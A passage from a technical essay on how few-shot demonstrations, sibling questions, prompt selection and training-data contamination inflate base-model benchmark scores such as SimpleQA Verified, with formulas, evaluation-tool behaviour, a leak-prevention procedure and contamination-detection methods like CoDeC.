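The lower bound is useful when we don't know where the demonstrations behind a published score came from. If DeepSeek had taken all 25 demonstrations from the test questions and still scored those questions, V4-Flash's 30.1 would correspond to a clean score of 28.3 and V4-Pro's 55.2 to 54.1, which would still put V4-Pro far ahead.

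### Fixed, random and similar examples

So far, every prompt has contained the same demonstrations. If they vary, the inflation depends on f, the share of scored questions that appear solved in their own prompts:

s = p + f(c − p)

An evaluator might instead draw k new demonstrations at random for every target question and forget to exclude the target. Each question then has a k/N chance of appearing in its own prompt. On average, k of the N questions leak this way, the same number as with a fixed set. The actual number varies with a standard deviation of √(k(1 − k/N)), or 4.9 for k = 25 and N = 1,000.

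Choosing examples by searching the test set for the questions most similar to the target inflates the score much more. The closest match is the target itself, so every prompt includes the answer to the question it asks.

| How the evaluator chooses 25 demonstrations from 1,000 test questions | Leaked questions | Reported score if p = 30% and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed set | 25 | 31.75% |
| New random draw for each question | usually 15 to 35 | usually 31.1% to 32.4% |
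| Most similar questions | 1,000 | 100% |

A score of 100% on SimpleQA Verified would look suspicious. Leaks are harder to notice when the examples are drawn at random, because they are scattered over a thousand different prompts. Separate random draws for two models also add noise to the difference between their scores, with a standard deviation of about half a point.

Some tests use a different set of demonstrations for each subject, so the leaks add up across subjects. *SAKE* (2026), a multiple-choice test of knowledge about software architecture, uses five demonstrations in each of eight categories, so 40 questions could have leaked even though each prompt contains only five. The researchers removed all 40 and scored the remaining 2,114 questions, both zero-shot and 5-shot. If they had left the 40 in, a model with a clean accuracy of 80% would have gained almost 0.4 points in the 5-shot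 test.

Overlapping benchmarks can also cause leaks. SimpleQA Verified is a subset of SimpleQA, so 25 random SimpleQA questions include about six that are also in SimpleQA Verified. Using all 25 as demonstrations for SimpleQA Verified without checking for overlap would add 0.4 points to the score at p = 30%.

### Sibling questions

Removing the demonstrations from the scored questions still leaves in any questions closely related to them. If m of the N scored questions are closely related to a demonstration in the prompt, and the demonstrations raise accuracy on those m questions by g, the overall score is inflated by (m/N) × g.

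SimpleQA has 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities. Five random demonstrations have a 13% chance of including at least one of them, and 25 have a chance of about 50%. If one gets into the prompt and is excluded from scoring, but the model's accuracy on the other 118 rises from 5% to 10%, the model gets about six more answers right. Copying all five demonstrations in the SimpleQA case above added only about three. The 5% and 10% are guesses, but they show that a single related question in the prompt can inflate the score more than scoring the model on the demonstrations themselves.

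Demonstrations from the test set give some legitimate help. One about the founding of Motavita (1816) shows that the answer can be just a year, as a good demonstration should. But it may also lead a model that has learned nothing about Turbo (founded in 1840) to answer with a year in the same century, which makes it more likely to be right by chance.

An example question about an Indian transport office reveals more about the other answers. Haas and colleagues list one question whose answer is LD-04, the code for Androth in Lakshadweep, and another whose answer is NL-08, the code for Phek in Nagaland. If the first is used as an example, a model can work out that the second answer probably starts with NL and ends in two digits. If ten numbers seem equally likely, it has a 10% chance of guessing correctly without having learned the code.

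Siblings can also lower a score. WinoGrande, a test of pronoun-like puzzles, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. In a pair that *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* quotes, Sarah is a better surgeon than Maria, so Maria gets the easier cases in one sentence and Sarah gets the harder cases in the other. If one sentence is a demonstration and the other is a test item, a model that copies the demonstration's answer will always be wrong. But a model that has learned that paired sentences have opposite answers could get the test item right every time without understanding it.

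Base models seem to pick up this structure easily. When the researchers let four of them keep generating text after answering, the models wrote out between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande's test questions with the right answers. Two of the four reproduced very little of most other benchmarks. The researchers therefore attribute the WinoGrande matches to its paired questions, since a model that has seen one question in a pair can construct the other.

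Sibling questions are a much bigger problem when the evaluator searches for demonstrations similar to the target question. If the evaluator excludes only the target question, the search returns its closest siblings. The prompt for a question about one Colombian municipality would probably be full of questions about other Colombian municipalities.

### Answers that happen to match

Even when the prompt contains no siblings of the test question, a model can score a point by accident if it copies an answer from the examples. *CME-SpectrumBench*, a test on physics spectra, guards against this by using examples whose answers differ from the correct one.

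Their scoring rule shows why exact overlap isn't the only risk. An answer x receives

score = γ² / ((x − x₀)² + γ²)

where x₀ is the true value and γ is a tolerance, 0.003 electronvolts for energies. One prompt gives the energies of its three examples as 2.71, 15.98 and 8.01. If the true value for the target were 8.013, copying 8.01 would earn half a point. At a true value of 8.02 it would earn 0.08, and at 8.1 practically nothing. SimpleQA Verified has a cruder version of the same problem, because any number inside the acceptable range earns the full point.

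For most SimpleQA questions, accidental matches between demonstration answers and test answers should add very little to the score. Suppose ten of 1,000 questions share an answer with one of five demonstrations, and the model recalls 30% of the answers and repeats a random demonstration answer for half of the rest. It then gains, on average, 10 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.7 right answers, or 0.07 percentage points. The effect could be far larger on tests with few possible answers, such as yes-or-no questions.

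### Choosing the examples by their score

A score can be too high even if the prompt contains no test questions, closely related questions or matching answers. An evaluator who tries ten sets of demonstrations on the test questions and reports the best result has used the test answers to choose the prompt.

Part of the winner's lead is luck, and a short calculation shows how much. Assume that all the sets are equally good in the long run, and that any two of them lead to different results on a share d of the questions, with one set producing a right answer and the other a wrong one. If question i comes out right with probability qᵢ under a random set, two sets disagree on it with probability 2qᵢ(1 − qᵢ), and it contributes half of that, qᵢ(1 − qᵢ), to the variance in the number of right answers. If the questions vary independently, the scores of the sets therefore have a standard deviation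 of

σ = √(d / 2N)

The best of m sets scores about 1.16σ above their average for m = 5, 1.54σ for m = 10 and 1.87σ for m = 20. The table shows this difference in points for d = 10%.

| Scored questions | Best of 5 sets | Best of 10 sets | Best of 20 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 4,326 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

On SimpleQA Verified, picking the highest-scoring of ten equally good sets of demonstrations adds 1.1 points to the score. Including five leaked demonstrations among the scored questions would add only 0.35 points for a model with an accuracy of p = 30%.

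In practice, some sets of demonstrations really are better than others. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten sets will appear to beat the average by 1.9 points on 1,000 questions. About 1.3 of those points would carry over to new questions, and the other 0.6 would disappear. Even the 1.3-point gain makes the comparison unfair to a model whose evaluator tried only one set.

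Choosing the highest-scoring set of demonstrations also tends to favor leaks that the evaluator doesn't know about, so the chosen set may be the one that leaks the most. If the candidate sets come from the scored questions, a set of five that the model would otherwise get wrong gains five right answers, while a set of five that it would get right anyway gains none. A set that includes a Colombian municipality also has an advantage over one that doesn't.

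Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, measured how much prompt selection had contributed to earlier few-shot results. They gave nine GPT-type models five solved facts at a time from LAMA, the fill-in-the-blank test, with about 12 wordings for each of 41 relations. They chose a wording either by its accuracy on test questions, as earlier researchers had done, or by using only the five solved facts, for example by hiding each in turn and checking how well the model predicted it from the other four.

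Wordings chosen by test accuracy scored 5 to 7 points higher than those chosen by methods limited to five facts. Those methods closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best one, so the whole gap is roughly 6 to 12 points. Perez and colleagues conclude that earlier work greatly overestimated how well models do with only a few examples.

Some of that gap is probably luck. The researchers tested each wording on 120 questions per relation and apparently used the same questions to choose the best wording and to score it. With d = 10%, the best of 12 equally good wordings would lead by 3.3 points, and with d = 20% by 4.7. Averaging over 41 relations doesn't cancel this out, because luck raises the winner's score for each relation. But the best wordings for one model also worked reasonably well for others of similar size, which suggests that many were genuinely better.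 The same mechanism applies to the choice of demonstrations, but the figures don't transfer directly because the experiment varied the wording and averaged over the order of the examples.

Developers still select demonstrations by their results. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the report on a base model from the Russian company Yandex, says that for standard reasoning benchmarks the developers chose demonstrations that gave consistently strong results across several models. They had found that the quality and length of the worked examples could change scores substantially. They don't say whether they compared the candidates on the test questions themselves.

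Choosing demonstrations by their test scores inflates the result less when the scores are averaged over several models, because a set that does well by chance on one model is less likely to do so on all of them. If chance affects four models independently, their average score varies by chance half as much as a single model's score. The report describes no such selection for its factual tests, which use four or five demonstrations.

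For public benchmarks in general, the Yandex developers first try to reproduce other models' published scores and then adopt settings that come reasonably close. This is safer than choosing the settings that give the highest score, but if a published score is inflated, settings chosen to match it may inflate new scores too.

Sometimes researchers have few questions outside the test set for choosing prompts. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) had ten development questions, too few to guide improvements to its prompts, and it acknowledges a higher risk of fitting the prompts to the test questions. It avoided automatic prompt optimisation and preferred simple prompts. Its two test sets had only 100 and 28 questions. By the calculation above, the best of five equally good prompts would lead by 2.6 points on the first and by about 5 on the second.

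### Three HumanEval problems

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* contains a current example of test questions used as demonstrations, although it concerns programming rather than recall. All 164 Python problems in HumanEval are test problems, and the paper's example prompts begin with the first three and their solutions.

The three demonstrations also count towards the score. The paper reports 164 evaluated problems, and the results are consistent with that number. The models made four attempts at each problem, so a score over 164 problems is a multiple of 1/656. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 76.37% is 501/656. Leaving out the three demonstrations would give 644 attempts, and the nearest possible scores would be 76.24% and 76.40%.

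Whether this inflated the scores depends on a detail that the paper doesn't explain. The evaluation software may have dropped each of the three from its own prompt and put another problem in its place. If it didn't, and the models copied all three solutions perfectly, the correction gives the lowest possible clean scores:

| Base model | Reported HumanEval score | Lowest clean score | Largest possible inflation |
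|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 76.37% | 75.93% | 0.44 |
| Hy3-preview | 88.72% | 88.51% | 0.21 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 98.78% | 98.76% | 0.02 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0.00 |

The inflation is under half a point even in the worst case, and it would narrow ERNIE's lead slightly. Benchmark questions in the training data, the paper's main subject, have far larger effects.

The choice of prompt template could matter more. The researchers ran HumanEval with three templates and reported each model's highest score to estimate its best performance. If two templates give different results on 10% of the problems, the best of three equally good templates would score about 1.5 points higher than a single template would on average, or somewhat less because each result averages four attempts. The comparison between the four models is reasonably fair because all of them were tested with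 the same three templates. But a model from another report that used only one template would be at a disadvantage in a comparison with these scores.

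## Keeping the examples out of the test set

An evaluator can prevent nearly all demonstration leakage with little effort before the first run. The best method depends on which solved questions are available besides the scored ones.

### Where the demonstrations can come from

If a benchmark has a training or development portion, as TriviaQA does, the demonstrations should come from there. That way, every test question still counts toward the score, and the examples follow the conventions of the answer key. The training portions of some older benchmarks contain paraphrased test questions, but a random draw rarely picks one.

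Writing the demonstrations by hand is the next best choice, and for SimpleQA Verified it is usually the best one available. It takes perhaps an hour for five examples and most of a day for 25, including checking every answer against a source. All 1,000 questions still count toward the score, so it remains comparable with scores that others computed on the full set.

Hand-picked examples can still come from the test set by accident. The Inspect Evals documentation page *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified* illustrates both sets with real test questions, including one about the age gap between George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry. Copying that question into a prompt for SimpleQA Verified leaks a test question into the demonstrations. The question about Michio Sugeno's award, which descriptions of SimpleQA often use as an example, carries the same risk.

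An evaluator who has to use test questions can set aside a fixed block of them and remove it from scoring for every model. This costs k questions and makes the score slightly harder to compare with scores on the full set. Suppose a model gets a share p of the N − k remaining questions right and would have got x of the k removed questions right without seeing them solved. Its score on the full set would have been

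((N − k)p + x) / N

Suppose a test set of N = 1,000 questions includes the k demonstrations, and the model answers p = 30% of the other questions correctly. Its measured accuracy is then between 29.85% and 30.35% for k = 5, and between 29.25% and 31.75% for k = 25, depending on how many of the demonstrations it answers correctly.

An evaluator has to leave the same block out of zero-shot runs and runs with a different k, or the scores will be based on different questions. The easiest way is to draw the largest block first. To compare 0, 5 and 25 demonstrations, the evaluator can draw 25 questions, use the first five for the 5-shot test, and score all three tests on the other 975.

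Dikaios and colleagues followed this principle in their tests of whether one sentence follows from another. They drew ten random sets of 15 demonstrations, removed all 150 from the data, and scored every prompting condition on the rest. In the one dataset with unequal numbers of each label, they drew demonstrations in proportion to the labels, so removing them didn't change the mix of labels. Ten sets of 15 would use up 15% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified.

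The last option is to draw new demonstrations for each target question from all the other test questions. Every question still counts toward the score, and the result doesn't depend on a single set of examples. A question will appear with its answer in the prompts for other questions, but this does no harm because the model's weights don't change between prompts.

The drawback is that any prompt can contain siblings of the question being tested. On the full SimpleQA, with five random demonstrations per question, roughly 15 of the 119 questions on Colombian municipalities would have a question about another municipality in their prompt. With 25 demonstrations, about 60 would. The evaluator therefore has to exclude siblings separately for every question.

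In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested small base models on TriviaQA, *Jeopardy!* questions and facts from Wikidata. They chose five random examples for each question and excluded the tested question, which takes only a line of code. They cut large datasets down to 5,000 questions. If the examples came from the same 5,000, skipping the exclusion would have let about five questions on average appear among their own examples and raised the score by less than 0.1 points.

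### Using the questions discarded from SimpleQA

The 3,326 SimpleQA questions that Haas and colleagues left out of SimpleQA Verified are an obvious source of examples in the same style. Drawing from them at random is risky because half were near-repeats of other questions. Whether a discarded question is suitable depends on why it was removed.

| Reason for removal | Questions | Suitable as a demonstration? |
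|---|---|---|
| Near-repeat (same source page, similar meaning or similar wording) | 1,662 | No, it may have a sibling in the test set |
| Source website restricts use by AI developers | 809 | Technically yes, but the restriction may still matter |
| Over-represented answer type or topic | 637 | Yes |
| Sources conflict | 145 | No, the answer may be wrong |
| Too easy | 73 | Yes |

Haas and colleagues removed near-repeats, which left 2,664 questions, and 1,000 of those went into SimpleQA Verified. If each removed near-repeat matched one of the 2,664, and that question was as likely as any other to reach the final set, then as a rough estimate, 19% of all the discarded questions have a near-repeat in SimpleQA Verified. Five demonstrations drawn at random from the discarded questions would have about a 65% chance of including at least one of these, and 25 would include about five on average.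 Each would probably help with only one test question, so it would raise the score by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

Because Haas and colleagues removed near-repeats first, every question they removed later had already passed the same checks as the 1,000 they kept. So none of the 710 questions in the two "yes" rows should share a source page with a test question or be nearly identical to one in meaning. These questions are also likely to be easier than the test questions, since Haas and colleagues preferred to keep the hard ones, but this is no disadvantage for demonstrations.

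Matching on the question or its identifier is a safer way to find the discarded questions than matching on the answer, because Haas and colleagues corrected some of the answers. An evaluator who doesn't know why a question was removed can repeat the checks for source pages, meaning and wording against the 1,000 test questions.

These checks can miss weaker relationships. For example, two questions about the same person can have different source pages and little wording in common, yet one may give away the other's answer. The evaluator should therefore read the test questions closest to each demonstration. The evaluator should also check the answers, since about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty.

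### The procedure

The following pseudocode is for a fixed set of demonstrations. The pool can be a separate set of questions or the test set itself.

```
random = generator(seed)
demos  = random.draw(k, from = pool sorted by id)
block  = text of the demos as it will stand in the prompt
scored = test questions whose id is not among the demos

for each question q in scored:
    if block contains the text of q:
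        stop with an error

for each demo d and each question q in scored:
    if q and d share a source page, or similarity(q, d) > limit:
        remove q from scored

for each question q in scored:
    if block contains an accepted answer to q:
        remove q from scored

save seed, demo ids, removed ids, block, number of questions in scored
```

Sorting by identifier keeps the draw the same if someone reorders the file. The evaluator draws the demonstrations once, before running any model, and uses the same block for every model. Identifiers must refer to the same questions in both files, but they may not if the pool and the test set come from different datasets. The error in the first loop catches this mismatch if the questions are worded the same in both files.

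Removing a demonstration's siblings from scoring makes sense when the test set contains only one or two. If there are many, as with a question about a Colombian municipality in the full SimpleQA, it is better to replace the demonstration. Replacement is also better whenever the demonstration pool is separate from the test set, because all the test questions can then be scored.

For SimpleQA Verified, the similarity limit has to be lower than the cosine similarity of 0.77 that Haas and colleagues used. They already removed pairs above that value, so repeating their check would find almost nothing. Five demonstrations and the 995 other questions form 4,975 pairs, but taking only the 20 closest questions for each demonstration leaves 100 pairs, few enough to read by hand.

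The answer check should match whole words, so that "12" doesn't match "1912". If the key gives an acceptable range, the script has to compare the numbers in the block with that range. Some matches will be coincidences. For instance, a demonstration question that mentions 1915 matches every test question whose answer is 1915. If 100 of the test answers were bare years spread evenly over a century, this would affect one question on average. Removing that test question is harmless, but if the demonstration is hand-written, it is easier to leave the year out of the demonstration.

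Here is the procedure for SimpleQA Verified with five demonstrations taken from the test set. The last two removals are assumed for the example.

| Check | Questions removed | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| (full set) | | 1,000 |
| Used as a demonstration | 5 | 995 |
| Shares a source page with a demonstration | 0 | 995 |
| Sibling found by similarity and reading | 1 | 994 |
| Answer occurs in the demonstrations | 2 | 992 |

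If a model answers 298 of the 992 test questions correctly, its score is 30.04%. Dividing by the original 1,000 questions by mistake gives 29.8%, which is too low. If the eight example questions were also scored and the model got them all right with help from the prompt, its score would be 30.6%.

The list of removed questions must be final before anyone looks at the results. Otherwise the evaluator could decide whether to remove a doubtful question based on which models answered it correctly.

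### What evaluation tools do

Most evaluators don't write this code themselves. Many use EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source tool used in hundreds of papers. The code in its *Task Class* has no version number and may be newer than release 0.4.12 of May 11, 2026, which EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness* (2026) describes.

In lm-evaluation-harness, a task's configuration can name the portion of the dataset, or "split", that supplies the demonstrations. This setting is empty by default, according to the *Task Configuration Reference*. If it is left empty, the code looks for a training split, then a validation split, and finally a test split. Before using test questions, it logs a warning that this is "not recommended", but the run continues.

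Whether the tool removes the current question from its own prompt seems to depend on whether the configuration names the test split as the source of demonstrations. If it does, the code passes the current question to the sampler, which draws the examples and can then leave that question out. If the configuration names no source and the tool falls back on the test split, the code doesn't pass the question on, so the question can appear with its answer in its own prompt unless the sampler has another safeguard. Naming the test split explicitly is therefore safer than relying on the fallback, though neither setting excludes siblings.

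The tool also supports the better options. Its configuration accepts a fixed list of examples, which can be hand-written. To use a block from the test set as demonstrations, the evaluator can choose the "first_n" sampler instead of the random one and list the question numbers to score. With five demonstrations, the list would run from 5 to 999, counting from zero. lm-evaluation-harness' *Entry Points* describes a separate seed for drawing random demonstrations.

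The tool can save prompts and reuse them in later runs, though this is off by default. It identifies saved prompts by the task's name, the number of demonstrations and several technical settings, but not by the seed or the demonstrations. If this feature is on, someone who fixes a leak and reruns the test may get the old prompts unless they rebuild the saved file.

The number of demonstrations can also differ from what the evaluator expects. If a task's configuration sets the number to zero, the prompt will contain no demonstrations even when the evaluator requests five. lm-evaluation-harness' *Common Pitfalls* also warns that leaving the number out may not be the same as setting it to zero. The evaluator can check the actual number by counting the demonstrations in a saved prompt.

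FlexEval, from the Japanese company SB Intuitions, can compare each drawn example with the target question and draw again if the two inputs are identical. After a set number of failed attempts, it stops and reports a data leak error. Stopping is better than logging a warning, which is easy to overlook among hundreds of lines of output. The comparison only finds exact matches, so a paraphrase would pass.

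*Source code for composer.datasets.in_context_learning_evaluation* shows that MosaicML's Composer uses the current question's position in the dataset to exclude it from the examples, and draws a replacement. This works even if two questions have the same wording but different answers, but fails if the dataset contains the same question twice, because the second copy has a different position.

AISBench, which builds on the OpenCompass framework, can use the same examples for every question or draw new ones at random for each. The random option has settings for the number of examples and the seed (43 by default), but neither setting excludes the target question from the draw. Anyone who uses it to draw examples from a test set should check whether any target question appears among its own examples. With fixed examples, the evaluator knows which questions to remove from the test set.

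Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests, avoids the problem by not using demonstrations. In version 2-A of its SimpleQA tasks, from February 16, 2026, the listed settings cover the temperature, the output length and the grader, but not few-shot examples. Without demonstrations, the tasks are unsuitable for most base models as they stand. An evaluator who adds demonstrations also has to keep them out of the test set. Greedy decoding requires changing the default temperatures, which are 0.5 for SimpleQA and 1.0 for SimpleQA Verified.

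### What papers and model reports disclose

Drawing demonstrations from the test set goes back at least to GPT-3's evaluation on the Winograd puzzles. Brown and colleagues disclose this, but they don't mention leaving out the target question or its twin (most of these puzzles, like WinoGrande's sentences, come in pairs).

Any overlap between the demonstrations and the test puzzles can't have changed GPT-3's result much. On 273 puzzles, GPT-3 scored 88.3% zero-shot and 88.6% with seven demonstrations, or 241 and 242 right answers. If the researchers did not exclude the target puzzle from the demonstrations, the prompts for about seven puzzles would have included the answer. GPT-3 would have got roughly six of those right anyway, so copying would have added about one right answer. That equals the whole gain from the demonstrations, but a difference of one puzzle is also well within chance.

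Recent reports on base models often disclose less than Brown and colleagues did. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the number of demonstrations for nearly every benchmark, but it does not identify their source in its section on base models or in its appendix of evaluation details, which is about search and writing.

The model card Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2-Base* likewise lists five demonstrations for SimpleQA and for its Chinese counterpart without describing where they came from.

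This isn't evidence of a leak in either case. The developers may have written the examples by hand, used questions discarded from SimpleQA, or taken test questions and removed them from scoring. Readers can't tell from the label "25-shot" which of these they did, or whether the demonstrations counted towards the score. If the demonstrations did count, they would inflate the score only slightly. The larger problem is that nobody outside the company can repeat the test, since a different set of examples may give a different score.

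Full disclosure takes only a few lines. For a test with hand-written demonstrations, this would cover the main points: "We gave all models the same five hand-written demonstrations, which are printed in the appendix. We compared the demonstrations with all 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified, found no shared answers or related questions, and scored the models on all 1,000."

### What a report should state

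- The name and version of the test set, and how many questions counted towards the score.
- The number of demonstrations in the prompts that the models actually received.
- The source of the demonstrations, and whether every question and every model had the same ones.
- The demonstrations themselves, in order. If they changed from question to question, the seed and the saved prompts serve the same purpose.
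- How the evaluator kept target questions and siblings out of the prompts, with any similarity limit and the identifiers of the removed questions.
- Whether the evaluator tried other demonstrations or templates, on which questions, and how they chose between them.
- One complete prompt, exactly as the model received it, with the stop string, token limit and decoding method.
- The grading method, including the grader model and its instructions if there was one.
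- The evaluation tool and its version, with the task configuration and any changes to it.

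## When the test set is already in the training data

Even if no demonstrations are scored, a model's score can be inflated because it may have read the test questions and their answers during pre-training. The formula for leaked demonstrations, s = p + f(c − p), also covers this case if f is the share of scored questions whose answers the model memorised from the benchmark. On a 1,000-question test with a clean accuracy of p = 30% and perfect recall of memorised answers, scoring 25 demonstrations adds 1.75 percentage points to the score, while having memorised the answers to 200 questions adds 14.

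Test questions reach training data by several routes. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a tool for searching web-scale text for exact matches, found benchmarks that had taken their questions from the web, online quizzes that reused benchmark questions, and blogs and papers that printed them as examples. In most of the contaminated entries, both the question and the answer matched. The SimpleQA question about Michio Sugeno's award has probably entered many training sets because it was printed as an example.

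### How demonstrations bring back a memorised file

A benchmark file is a long list of questions in a fixed layout. A few-shot prompt looks like an excerpt from such a file, especially if the demonstrations come from the same benchmark as the target question. If a base model has memorised the file, the most likely continuation of the prompt is the answer to the target question, followed by the next questions in the file.

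In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* used this behaviour to test four base models on 20 benchmarks. The models were Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Tencent's Hy3-preview and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5. The researchers gave them ordinary few-shot prompts, mostly with five demonstrations. They disabled the stop strings and the model's own end-of-text signal, so each output ran to a fixed limit of between 256 and 4,096 tokens, depending on the benchmark. They then searched the outputs for test questions, ignoring the target question and the demonstrations.

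A test question counted as leaked only if a single generated item contained the whole question, the reference answer, and either all the options or the accompanying passage. Matching ignored capitalization and spacing, but paraphrases didn't count.

In one case, ERNIE received five solved questions from OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, and a target question about saving for a holiday. It answered, then wrote 15 more questions, 14 of which matched the test set completely and in order. On HumanEval, ERNIE and MiMo both reproduced a programming problem, including the misspelling "examble".

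The table shows the percentage of test questions that leaked, for seven of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.3 | < 0.1 | 0.3 | < 0.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | < 0.1 | < 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
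| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| WinoGrande (pronoun puzzles) | 12.7 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 14.4 |

TriviaQA is the closest of the 20 benchmarks to SimpleQA. Even 0.3% of its 17,944 questions is only about 54, so the detected leaks account for almost none of the models' TriviaQA scores of 84% to 89%.

### The Anti-Hack score

To measure how much a score depends on leaked questions, the researchers ran the benchmarks again in the normal way, marked every leaked question wrong, and kept the number of questions the same. They call the result the Anti-Hack score. These are the averages over all 20 benchmarks:

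| Base model | Original average | Anti-Hack average | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | 16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | 5.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | 1.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, and Hy3-preview rises from third to first.

The Anti-Hack score treats a model as if it would have got every leaked question wrong without the leak. This is far too harsh on OpenBookQA, where ERNIE's score drops from 98.6% to 14.2%, even though DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 95.8% with no detected leaks.

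A milder correction leaves the leaked questions out altogether. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, subtract a model's score on the clean questions from its score on the whole benchmark and call the difference the estimated performance gain. If s is the original score, A the Anti-Hack score and L the share of leaked questions, then

estimated gain = s − A / (1 − L)

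Applied to ERNIE's published results, this gives:

| Benchmark | Original | Anti-Hack | Score on questions with no detected leak | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 98.6 | 14.2 | 97.3 | 1.3 |
| GSM8K | 91.2 | 17.2 | about 86.5 | about 4.7 |
| GPQA-Main | 59.2 | 32.8 | 50.2 | 9.0 |

On GPQA-Main, the other three models scored between 47.5% and 50.9%, so the leak could account for ERNIE's whole lead. But averaged over the 20 benchmarks, the estimated gain from the leak is only about one point, and ERNIE would still rank first without it.

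This correction is probably too mild. A model that can write out 85% of a test set has most likely also trained on the questions where no leak was detected. There is very strong evidence that ERNIE's training data contained test questions, but it is less clear that ERNIE is the weakest of the four models, because its last place depends on giving it no credit for questions it might have answered correctly without the leak.

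The WinoGrande results need separate treatment because a model that sees one sentence of a pair can construct the other. The study's prompt makes this easier because its first two demonstrations are such a pair, with "despised" in one sentence and "enjoyed" in the other. The researchers warn against reading these matches as leaks, but they still count as wrong in the Anti-Hack score. This lowers each model's WinoGrande score by 10 to 13 points and its overall average by 0.5 to 0.6 points, which is more than a third of the total loss for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Hy3-preview.

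### Why a low leak rate doesn't clear a model

The researchers say that a leakage rate of zero means only that their probe found nothing. Their strict rule can miss many leaked problems. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's problems, and ERNIE wrote out 98.8% of them, but only 6.1% counted as leaked because the rule also required the generated code to match the reference solution in HumanEval+, which can differ from the one in HumanEval.

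The probe also works best when a model has learned the questions in the order of the file. If the training data contained them shuffled or scattered over many web pages, the prompt doesn't indicate which question comes next. The model might still give the memorised answer to each question when asked. Reproducing a question word for word is much harder than answering it.

A leak can also go unnoticed because it doesn't raise the base model's final score. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pre-training of four small base models on 25 billion tokens. In one version, they mixed five copies each of the GSM8K test questions and a programming test into the first 2 billion tokens. Scores jumped after the models trained on the copies, then fell back to roughly the level of the versions trained without them.

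The gap between the contaminated and clean models reappeared after tuning, although the tuning data contained no test questions. With one exception, the contaminated models scored more than 2 points higher, and the largest gap was about 4 points. When a tuned model outscores its base model, the gain may therefore come from test questions seen in earlier training rather than from improved ability. These were mathematics and programming tasks, and the results may differ for rare facts.

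### Detecting contamination with demonstrations

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) uses demonstrations differently, to detect whether a dataset was in a model's training data. Its method, Contamination Detection via Context (CoDeC), measures the probability the model assigns to an item from the dataset, first alone and then after another item from the same dataset. The model doesn't have to write anything.

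If the dataset is new to the model, the added item reveals its style, vocabulary and layout, so the next item becomes easier to predict. If the model has memorised the dataset, the added item teaches it little and can disturb the memorised sequence of words, so the probability tends to fall. For each item x, CoDeC calculates

Δ(x) = average log-probability of x's tokens after another item − the same average without it

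The CoDeC score is the percentage of items for which Δ(x) is negative. Zawalski and colleagues skip each item's first ten tokens, because the change from one text to the next causes noise there, and average Δ(x) over five random choices of the added item.

Zawalski and colleagues tested the method on 13 models whose training data is public. They compared datasets each model was trained on with datasets it was not trained on, and the training dataset scored higher in 99.9% of comparisons. That figure was 75.7% when the score used only the probability of the text, without an added item. Nearly all training datasets scored above 80% and nearly all the others scored below 60%. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores in between as ambiguous.

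Qwen2.5 is a useful test of CoDeC on a model whose training data isn't public. Its developers deliberately trained it on GSM8K's training questions but removed questions that overlapped heavily with the test set. CoDeC gave the 1.5-billion-parameter base model a contamination score of 99% on the training questions and 24% on the test questions.

Scores below 80% are harder to interpret, and they don't rule out contamination. Qwen2.5 models scored between 57% and 71% on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen2.5 only excels at math thanks to memorized training data* reports on a study that attributes these models' progress on such benchmarks mainly to contamination.

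Running CoDeC on an older model that can't have seen the benchmark gives a useful baseline. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) did this for GSM8K with Pythia-1.4B, whose training data predates the benchmark. Pythia-1.4B scored 1.3%, while Qwen3-4B scored 28.2%, which would look harmless on its own. On GSM8K+, a replacement set, all five models in the comparison scored 0%.

CoDeC has several limits that matter for a recall test:

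- In a very diverse dataset, one item says little about the next, so even unseen data can score up to 60%. SimpleQA covers many unrelated topics and may well have this problem.
- Labels such as "Question:" lower the score if they weren't in the training data. It is safer to test the bare questions, but SimpleQA's are so short that skipping ten tokens discards a large part of each.
- The largest models tend to score low on everything, so a low score is weaker evidence for them.
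- Training on closely related questions also raises the score. A high score doesn't prove that the test set itself was in the training data.
- Some tuned models can't be tested. GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset because it kept trying to end the text or switch to a chat.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found that no detection method was consistently reliable across types of contamination, kinds of access to the model and stages of training.

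### When the fact and the leak give the same answer

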